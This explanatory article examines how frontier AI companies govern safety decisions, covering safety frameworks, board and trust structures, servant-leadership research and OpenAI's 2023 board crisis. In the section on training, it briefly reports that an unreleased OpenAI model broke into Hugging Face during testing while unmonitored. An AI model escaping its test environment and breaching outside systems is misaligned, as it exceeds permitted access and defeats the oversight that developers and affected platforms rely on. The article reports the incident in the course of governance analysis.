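# Leadership and governance in AI companies: servant leadership, safety boards and participation in decisions

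## Who decides in an AI company

Corporate governance is the rules and offices through which people direct a company and hold its managers to account. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it also covers whether a model is too dangerous to build or sell. A safety decision is a decision to train, test, release, delay, restrict or halt an AI model, or to disclose an incident, where possible harm is part of the reason. Governments have begun to regulate these decisions, but the companies still make most of them.

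Proposals for improving how AI companies make decisions take several approaches. Some rely on the leader's character. One example is servant leadership, the management writer Robert Greenleaf's idea that a leader's first task is to serve those led. Founders and their lawyers have mostly worked on structure instead, giving a board, committee or trust a safety mandate, which is a written duty or power to put safety ahead of profit in some decisions. Advocates of participatory governance want staff, users or the public to take part in decisions, through anything from a consultation to a vote. Others favour decentralised oversight, in which several independent bodies watch the company so that no single board or executive is the only check. Each proposal would change an existing process, which is easiest to understand by following one AI model through it.

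### From training run to release

Suppose a company called Larch wants to build a new model. Larch is invented, but its procedures follow documents that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

Larch already has a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The rules depend on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built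 on these frameworks. To meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

The company decides for itself what is acceptable, though, and it can rewrite the rules. Anthropic's framework had reached its ninth version by July 2026. In February 2026 the company dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Williams and Freund came to support the change on balance, but pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and is therefore "grading its own homework".

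When Larch's researchers propose a training run and its executives grant the computing power, much of the formal safety process has not started. OpenAI must test the capabilities of every frontier model before releasing it, but its safety framework covers a model still in training only if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Even so, some safety decisions fall at this stage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest run on hold. The company had concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. Nobody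 was monitoring the model that escaped. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost, an expense that only senior executives can approve. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level.

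After training its model, Larch uses it internally, often well before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. This stage falls between research, which uses sandboxes, and public release, which brings protections against misuse.

Larch's safety team now tests the model. OpenAI's safety team runs automated evaluations and writes up the results in a Capabilities Report. It may add "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, or laboratory studies. A separate Safeguards Report covers the planned protections and the remaining risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards.

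The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. Management also controls the safety team's resources. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

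Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust are told afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers already create. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so Anthropic need not wait for one before releasing a model. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have required the board to approve models above a certain capability level, which they thought would be a relatively small burden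 on the company.

Larch's shareholders have no step of their own in any of this. Their influence runs through the directors they elect.

### What a board can do

A board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. It approves the largest commitments, such as a merger or a share issue, and can demand information from managers. OpenAI's board can also reverse a decision on a model or order a different course. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early draft, observed that putting this power in writing gives directors an option other than firing the chief executive.

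Boards rarely test models themselves, because directors are part-time and few have the staff or the computing access. When OpenAI gave its board's safety committee an independent role, it arranged for company leadership to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases (OpenAI, *Update on safety and security practices*). The directors therefore get most of their evidence from the managers whose judgement they are supposed to check. A board can avoid this dependence by bringing in outsiders. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic authorised its trust to request external review of a Risk Report, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

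A body's formal power is what it may do under its documents, while its effective power is what it can do in practice, given its information, staff and money and the likely reactions of everyone else. Larch's board may have a clear right to stop a release but be unable to use it because the directors learned of the problem too late or expect investors and staff to revolt. Engineers usually have no vote, but they have effective power because a company cannot train a model if enough of them refuse.

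### Whom the directors serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which means the law requires them to act for the company, beneficiaries or purpose they serve and not for themselves. The company's legal form determines whether directors may put safety ahead of profit and who can object if they don't. The rules below are mostly those of Delaware, where many large American companies register.

Directors of an ordinary company have a traditional duty to maximise stockholder value, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Stockholders can vote directors out, and a stockholder can sue on the company's behalf if directors breach their duties. The company's charter contains no public purpose that anyone could enforce. The board still has room to be cautious, because courts seldom second-guess an informed and disinterested business decision, and directors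 who delay a model can argue that a disaster would ruin the stockholders too.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Stockholders elect and remove the directors here too. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, only stockholders can sue over a failure to meet this duty. They must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. If Larch is worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs need about $2 billion of stock while it is unlisted, but only $2 million once it lists on a national exchange.

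Stockholders who get into court may still struggle to win, because a director meets the balancing duty with any informed, disinterested decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, the kinds of wrong for which a company cannot shield its directors from paying damages. People harmed by a model cannot sue under this law, since directors owe them no duty under it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require a public report. The PBC form therefore lets directors choose safety over profit but puts very little pressure on them to do so. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's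 benefit* (2026), that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

The remaining form puts a nonprofit or a trust in control of the company, through its shares or a right to choose its directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its mission. They often choose their own successors, so there is often no one outside the board who can vote them out. In the United States, the state attorney general is the main enforcer and can take directors to court for neglecting the mission, but members of the public generally cannot.

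An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, but a purpose trust exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside counsel on the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough can enforce Anthropic's trust. It is slightly odd that the company and its investors can sue the trustees for neglecting humanity's long-term benefit, when the trustees are meant to watch the company. The trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees appoint new ones.

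A company can combine these forms. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but a nonprofit foundation oversees OpenAI, while a trust elects part of Anthropic's board.

### Votes without money

Control of a company need not be proportional to ownership, because a company can issue classes of shares with different rights. Suppose Larch has 90 million Class A shares with one vote each and 10 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and every share earns the same dividend. The founders hold all of Class B. They are entitled to 10% of the profits, but they cast 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53%, and can elect the whole board even if every other shareholder objects.

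The same tool can serve a safety mandate. Larch could give a trust 100 new Class S shares that carry almost no claim on profits but elect three of its five directors. Investors would keep nearly all the profits and elect the other two directors. Anthropic's trust holds shares of roughly this kind, and Morley and colleagues describe their financial claim as very small. It also matters who can change the share rights. At Anthropic, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

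### Degrees of participation

Companies often speak of "involving" staff or the public, which can mean anything from sending a newsletter to granting a veto. The usual scale for measuring participation comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which Sherry Arnstein wrote after working on US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials stage a consultation to win people over or adjust their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people receive information, give opinions or get a few advisory seats, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism. People first gain real power at partnership, where they negotiate and share decisions with officials. They gain more through delegated power, which can include a majority of votes or a veto,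 and have full control at the top rung, citizen control.

Most arrangements inside AI companies fall around the middle of Arnstein's ladder. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which is informing. Anthropic asks its staff to criticize a draft Risk Report and passes their criticism to the two people who decide, which is consultation. OpenAI's advisory group has far more expertise than Arnstein's citizens' committees had, but its formal position is much like theirs because it advises and others decide. Anthropic's trust can veto a few narrow matters, such as the choice of external reviewers. The ladder measures how much power people have, but people with power won't necessarily use it for safety. Shareholders with a majority of votes, for example, are near the top and may well prefer a faster release.

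### Four questions for any case

One useful question when comparing companies is who holds formal power over a safety decision. The answer usually has to come from the company's charter or safety framework rather than its press releases. Another is who can override that person or body by reversing the decision, dismissing whoever made it or amending the rules.

The next question is which decisions the arrangement is known to have changed. A body that has never stopped or delayed anything may be working well out of public view, or managers may have had no reason to fear it, and its documents will look the same in both cases. The last question, what remains undisclosed, is therefore hard to separate from the others. Both companies reserve the right to redact what they publish about their models' risks. Anthropic undertakes to disclose the existence of each redaction and to aim to give a brief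 reason, so outsiders can at least see where information is missing.

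## Servant leadership: what it claims and what studies have found

At OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say on releasing a model, and at Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with one other officer, so a lot depends on who holds those jobs and how they treat the people below them. Servant leadership is a theory about how leaders should treat those people. Robert Greenleaf proposed it in *The Servant as Leader* (1970), an essay based more on experience than on scholarship. Management researchers have since run well over a hundred surveys to see whether it works.

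### Greenleaf's essays

Greenleaf took the idea from Hermann Hesse's story *Journey to the East*. In it, a servant called Leo does the chores for a group of travellers and keeps their spirits up with his singing. When Leo disappears, the group falls apart and abandons the journey. Years later the narrator learns that Leo was the head of the order that had sponsored the journey. Greenleaf concluded that a great leader is a servant first.

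Greenleaf used "first" to refer to the order of a person's motives. Some people begin by wanting to serve and later choose to lead, while others begin by wanting power or possessions and take up service once they are in charge, out of conscience or because people expect it. Greenleaf called these extreme types, with most people between them. He thought the natural servant was more likely to keep trying to work out what other people need.

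Motives are hard to observe, so Greenleaf also offered a test of results. Do the people the leader serves grow as persons, becoming "healthier, wiser, freer, more autonomous", and more likely to serve others in turn? Do the least privileged in society benefit, or at least lose nothing further? He admitted that this test is difficult to administer and that the results usually come late, so a leader has to act on a best guess and keep re-examining it. That advice is reasonable for running a school but less helpful for deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model, because a disaster could happen before the leader learns that the guess was wrong.

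The first essay is about individuals. Greenleaf complained that people approached society's problems entirely through systems and movements, which "do not make themselves". In his second essay, *The Institution as Servant*, he turned to organisations and argued that a better society depends on making the large existing institutions better at serving. He gave much of this work to trustees, whom he asked to care about everyone an institution touches, including employees, customers and communities. He also distrusted the usual pyramid with a single chief at the top, and preferred a team led by a first among equals.

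*A Followership View of Servant Leadership* (2019), a blog commentary from Embracing Followership, quotes Greenleaf's demand that trustees have "a total understanding of the institution", and remarks that organisations usually choose trustees for their experience in other areas of life. Directors who learn about a model's risks from management briefings fall far short of that standard.

### Two neighbouring ideas

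In participative leadership, subordinates share in decisions. People often treat it as part of servant leadership, and a college blog, Gustavus' *The Understanding and Practice of Servant-Leadership* (2012), lists shared decision-making among the theory's main features. But Greenleaf himself wrote that a goal may come from group consensus, or the leader may act on inspiration and simply say, "Let's go this way."

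A servant leader can therefore decide alone. The chief executive of Larch, the invented company from the previous section, might listen to every engineer, look after their careers and then set the release date without them. This could well be servant leadership, but it ranks no higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation. Another chief executive might put the date to a staff vote mainly to spread the blame, which would let staff participate but do little to serve them.

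In transformational leadership, a leader inspires and develops people so that they achieve the organisation's goals. Howard, Eva and Leroy (2025) say it quickly became the "gold standard" of leadership research in the 1990s. Eva, Robin and colleagues reviewed 285 articles and manuscripts from 1998 to 2018 in *Servant Leadership* (2019) and concluded that transformational leaders develop their followers as a means to the organisation's ends, while servant leaders treat that development as an end in itself. A transformational manager at Larch might send an engineer on a course because the company needs better safety tests by spring. A servant manager might send her because she wants to learn the subject, even if she then leaves for a university.

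### What the surveys found

In a typical study, employees fill in a questionnaire about their immediate boss, and the researchers compare the scores with an outcome such as job performance. Eva and colleagues counted 16 questionnaires for servant leadership and recommended three. The seven-item questionnaire by Robert Liden and co-authors includes the statement "My leader emphasizes the importance of giving back to the community."

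In 2018, Hoch, Bommer and Dulebohn pooled the results of such studies in a meta-analysis to test whether newer leadership styles explain anything that transformational leadership does not. Eva and colleagues report that servant leadership explained a further 12% of the variation in follower outcomes, compared with 6.2% for ethical leadership (promoting proper conduct) and 5.2% for authentic leadership (acting in line with one's own values). However, Hoch and co-authors had only eight studies of job performance and six of voluntary helping.

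The meta-analysis by Lee and colleagues (2020), also called *Servant Leadership*, covered 130 independent samples. The table gives its main results for individual employees. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and these figures include a correction for unreliable questionnaires. The last two columns show how much of the variation in each outcome transformational, authentic and ethical leadership explained together, before and after servant leadership was added.

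| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with servant leadership | Explained by the other three styles | Explained by all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 26 | 0.25 | 14% | 24% |
| Voluntary helping | 40 | 0.39 | 11% | 18% |
| Creativity | 16 | 0.40 | 15% | 17% |
| Speaking up | 7 | 0.25 | 11% | 12% |
| Harmful behaviour, such as theft | 9 | −0.27 | 27% | 27% |

The average correlation in meta-analyses of workplace behaviour is about 0.28, so these results are ordinary, except that those for helping and creativity are somewhat stronger. *A meta-analytic review of servant leadership consequences*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, also found positive relationships between servant leadership and a range of outcomes.

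Speaking up is the outcome that matters for safety decisions, and its correlation with servant leadership is one of the weaker ones in the table. The correlation of 0.25 corresponds to about 6% of the variation between people. It comes from seven samples totalling about 1,800 employees, and across different settings it could plausibly range from slightly below zero to 0.52. Servant leadership added one percentage point to the variation that the other styles already explained. When Lee and colleagues divided the explained variation in speaking up among the four styles, they attributed 39% to transformational leadership and 21% to servant leadership. On these numbers, a company that wanted its engineers to raise concerns would have no strong reason to choose servant leadership over transformational leadership.

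### From a boss's behaviour to an earlier warning

The argument that servant leadership makes an organisation safer starts with a leader who listens, admits mistakes and puts the staff's needs ahead of his or her own. The staff come to believe that they can report a problem without being humiliated or punished. They then report more problems, and managers hear about errors while there is still time to fix them.

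Researchers call the belief in the middle of this chain psychological safety. The term dates from the 1960s, but Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School developed it as a property of teams and made it widely known. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she defined it as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. Suppose a junior evaluator at Larch notices, two days before a launch, that her team ran its biological weapons tests on an outdated version of the model. Reporting this would delay the launch and embarrass her manager. If nobody else notices, whether Larch's safety framework catches the error before launch depends on how she expects her manager to react.

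Some evidence supports the first step. Eva and colleagues cite a study by Schaubroeck, Lam and Peng (2011) that linked servant leadership to psychological safety in teams. Hospitals are a closer parallel to hazardous work. In *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units. Staff felt psychologically safer where physicians invited and appreciated other people's contributions, and units where staff felt safer put more effort into improving care. That behaviour is much narrower than servant leadership, though, and a leader could do it without any of the motives Greenleaf described.

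Eva and colleagues list a 2016 study by Aamir Chughtai in which psychological safety helped to explain why employees with servant leaders spoke up more. Lee and colleagues tested other explanations. A good working relationship with the boss accounted for most of the indirect effect, and a sense that the company's procedures were fair accounted for a little. Trust in the leader had a negative effect (−0.11). Perhaps people who trust their boss assume that the boss has already seen the problem. The negative result could also be a statistical artifact, because estimates become unreliable when measures overlap as heavily as these do.

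*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units. The units with better leadership and better working relationships had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson's explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to report errors, while nurses elsewhere hid them. This makes incident counts hard to interpret, because an AI company that discloses twice as many incidents as another may be more dangerous or just more honest.

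Speaking up also achieves nothing if the people in charge go ahead anyway. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, recommended against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven crew members. The engineers had spoken up clearly and in time, but they had no power over the decision, and leaders do not give employees that power just by listening well.

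### Problems with the evidence

Most of the research cannot show that the leader's behaviour caused anything. Of the 159 correlational field studies that Eva and colleagues found, 130 measured everything at once, so the results may instead reflect members of successful teams rating their bosses more generously. Most of the others left two to four weeks between questionnaires, and none tested whether the effect ran in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues found a weaker link between servant leadership and job performance in studies that measured performance later.

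Experiments could help, but Eva and colleagues found just three, and only one tested servant leadership directly. Its participants read scenarios about a leader, which is quite different from working for one.

Fischer, Dietz and Antonakis (2023) argue in *A fatal flaw* that the questionnaires mix descriptions of what a leader does with judgements of whether the leader is good. For example, one item in Liden's questionnaire asks whether employees would seek their leader's help with a personal problem. A "yes" shows that they like or trust the leader but reveals very little about what the leader did.

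Fischer and co-authors tested the argument in four experiments that controlled what participants knew about a leader. Ratings of authentic, ethical and servant leadership depended on facts other than the leader's behaviour, such as past success or whether the leader shared the participant's values. The ratings also predicted objective outcomes even when the leader's behaviour did not vary. A purely evaluative measure, roughly "is this a good leader?", worked in much the same way. If they are right, the correlations in the table are real but don't show managers what to do differently.

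Some of the theory's own researchers have moved in this direction. Nathan Eva, who led the 2019 review, also led *An Inconvenient Truth* (2024), which compared questionnaires for 12 leadership styles using about 4,000 respondents in five countries. The questionnaires largely measured the same thing, mainly how warmly people felt about their relationship with the leader. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' earlier figures, in which servant leadership correlated at 0.82 with ethical leadership and 0.84 with authentic leadership. Wilmar Schaufeli's *New meta-analysis on leadership and work engagement* describes a similar result, in which five positive styles all had about the same relationship with employees' work engagement.

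Defenders can point out that Lee and colleagues found similar correlations whether employees rated their own performance or someone else did, so the results do not come only from employees who rate everything highly. Lee and colleagues conceded that this falls well short of proving cause and effect.

Dismissing perceptions may also be a mistake. Liden, Wang and Wang, in *The evolution of leadership* (2025), point out that a leader's effectiveness can depend on the traits followers perceive, whatever the leader's actual traits. This seems especially plausible for speaking up. Larch's evaluator will stay quiet if she expects her manager to punish her, even if she is wrong about the manager. This argument supports the correlation but doesn't show which behaviour would change her mind. In a commentary on that review, Fischer and co-authors answered that better statistics cannot fix a concept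 that mixes behaviour with evaluation. They would measure the two separately and then study how one affects the other, which looks like the right way to find out which behaviour matters.

### How far the findings reach

There is little direct evidence on servant leadership inside AI companies. The searches by Eva and by Lee both ended in 2018, about three years before Anthropic's founding, and the studies they collected come from places such as hospitals, hotels, schools and sales teams. The closest match in Eva and colleagues' review is probably a 2012 study by Peterson, Galvin and Lange of chief executives at American technology companies. Those who scored higher on servant leadership went on to run firms with a higher return on assets, but a company can raise that figure by releasing a product early.

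Another difficulty is that the research Liden and colleagues review deals mostly with work groups under junior and middle managers, although they think the theory applies to leaders at every level. Such managers can influence whether an engineer reports a fault, but they rarely decide whether to release a frontier model. Liden and colleagues also list the leader's use of power and authority among the subjects that researchers have neglected. This gap is unfortunate here because power over release decisions is most of what matters in an AI company.

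### Whom the leader serves

A leader who scores well on every servant leadership questionnaire might still serve the public badly while serving the staff well. Eva and colleagues describe the servant leader's priorities as followers first, the organisation second and the leader last. In nursing, the work that gives a nurse pride is usually also the work that keeps her patients safe. Staff at an AI company, however, may have spent a year on a model and own shares that will gain value if it sells. They may sincerely want to release it, while most of the people it could harm are outside the company.

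The questionnaire scores would barely reflect this. Suppose staff rate Larch's chief executive on Liden's seven items, each scored from 1 to 7, and give the lowest mark for concern with the community and full marks for everything else. The average would be 43 divided by 7, or about 6.1, which is a high score for someone who shows no interest in people outside the company.

Greenleaf's defenders can object that serving people is different from pleasing them. He wrote of their "highest priority needs", which may conflict with what they want now, and his test also considers the effect on the least privileged in society. One of the three questionnaires that Eva and colleagues recommend also scores leaders on courage and on holding people accountable. A servant leader could therefore tell staff that the launch is cancelled, even if this disappoints them.

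The theory permits that decision but does not require it. Greenleaf gave no rule for cases where the growth of the staff and the safety of outsiders conflict, so two sincere servant leaders could make opposite decisions about the same model. He also gave nobody formal power to overrule a leader who decides wrongly. His remedy was for people to give their allegiance only to leaders who have proved themselves as servants, which leaves the followers to judge. OpenAI's staff judged their leader in November 2023, when nearly all of them backed Sam Altman against a board whose duty was to the organisation's mission.

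## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI's founders had given its board the power to put the mission ahead of investors' interests, including by dismissing the chief executive. The directors used this power on Friday, November 17, 2023, to dismiss Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted him out were leaving the board. The episode is a clear test of whether directors who owe their duty to a mission can act against a company's investors and employees.

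### A board that answered to nobody

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment.

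The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and staff signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its Charter, a short statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. In the Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

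Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company. Where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote. According to the article *Non-profit motives*, the bylaws allowed a majority of directors to add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI but, as Confino (2023) reported, could not tell it what to do.

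In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three held no equity in OpenAI. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

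The board had six members, so removing Altman required four votes. If Brockman sided with Altman, all four other directors would have to vote for removal. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board reached that point after several directors left in quick succession.

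### Five days in November

The four directors prepared in secret. At the request of the outside directors, Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

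On Friday the four removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Fan and Nguyen note in their law review article that Brockman had no part in the decision. He lost his position as chair and then resigned from the company. One investor told Fortune (2023) that the directors had not kept investors informed.

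OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman and that a collapse would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that a collapse would be consistent with the mission. He also described a brief discussion that weekend about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

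Murati, meanwhile, was trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had co-founded the company that became the video service Twitch, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and it was ready to hire their colleagues too. Staff circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever had also changed sides, and the Associated Press (2023) quoted his promise to do everything he could "to reunite the company".

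The three outside directors relented on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but without his board seat. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor as chair, and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft. In his message to staff, which OpenAI published, Altman celebrated that the company had not lost a single employee and thanked Microsoft for being ready to welcome them all if the effort to save OpenAI had failed.

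### What the directors objected to

Toner wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that the dismissal concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had no desire to slow OpenAI's work. Many outsiders assumed instead that the directors had acted because they thought the company was moving too fast.

Helen Toner gave examples six months later, in an interview for The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). A forum post, *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, reproduces the main passage. Toner alleged that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also claimed that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate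 information about the company's few formal safety processes.

The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI staff expected a minor research preview and the underlying model had been available to developers for months. The allegation about safety processes is much more serious, because directors who get false information about safety checks cannot know whether the checks work. Toner argued that each incident had an innocent explanation, but that after years of such incidents the four directors could no longer believe what Altman told them.

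The final dispute was over Toner's own seat. In October 2023 she published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety record. She alleged that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. McCauley later testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The allegation concerns Altman's conduct, and there was a reasonable case against the paper itself. Sutskever considered it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported removing her.

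### The WilmerHale review and Altman's defenders

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons and that the dismissal was within its "broad discretion". But it found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had rushed, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman got his board seat back the day the summary was released.

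WilmerHale also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. When Toner and McCauley criticised OpenAI in The Economist in May 2024, Taylor and Summers cited this finding in reply and added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that their reply contradicted almost nothing Toner had alleged. She had accused Altman of misleading the old board, and his openness with the new one is weak evidence against that charge. The finding on product safety is also compatible with her account, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive's reports about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

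Altman's defenders have a better argument when they question the evidence. In his deposition, Sutskever admitted he had believed what Murati told him and had not checked it with the other people involved. For instance, the memo repeated a claim, which Murati had heard from another executive, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has said it would be wrong to call Altman's departure a firing.

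Outsiders cannot settle much of this, because OpenAI published only the summary of the review, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reported. Toner has said there are examples she cannot share. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman, but Musk's lawyers had not received a copy when Sutskever was deposed.

### Musk v. Altman

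More of the story came out in court in 2026. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI, put $38 million into it in its early years and left its board in 2018. His lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission to enrich insiders, and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026). Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI said Musk mainly wanted to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

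The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18 the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the dismissal included the claim against Microsoft. Because the claims were dismissed for being filed too late, the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the board was right about Altman.

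The testimony showed that complaints about Altman's honesty went beyond the outside directors. Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In recorded testimony, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her account matters more than Sutskever's memo because she was describing her own dealings with Altman. She had also worked for his return in 2023, so she is hard to dismiss as someone who had always wanted him gone.

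At the trial, Musk's lawyers also contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo contained a version of this allegation, but under questioning he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, testified that if the allegation was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was assuming the allegation was true, so his testimony is not evidence for it.

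Neither the WilmerHale summary nor this testimony indicates that the dismissal led OpenAI to delay or restrict a model. The directors were trying to restore their ability to oversee such decisions, but they lost their seats before they could exercise that oversight.

### Why legal power was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman or legally overruled its decision. The old directors agreed to the new board because, although they legally controlled OpenAI, its most valuable employees could leave.

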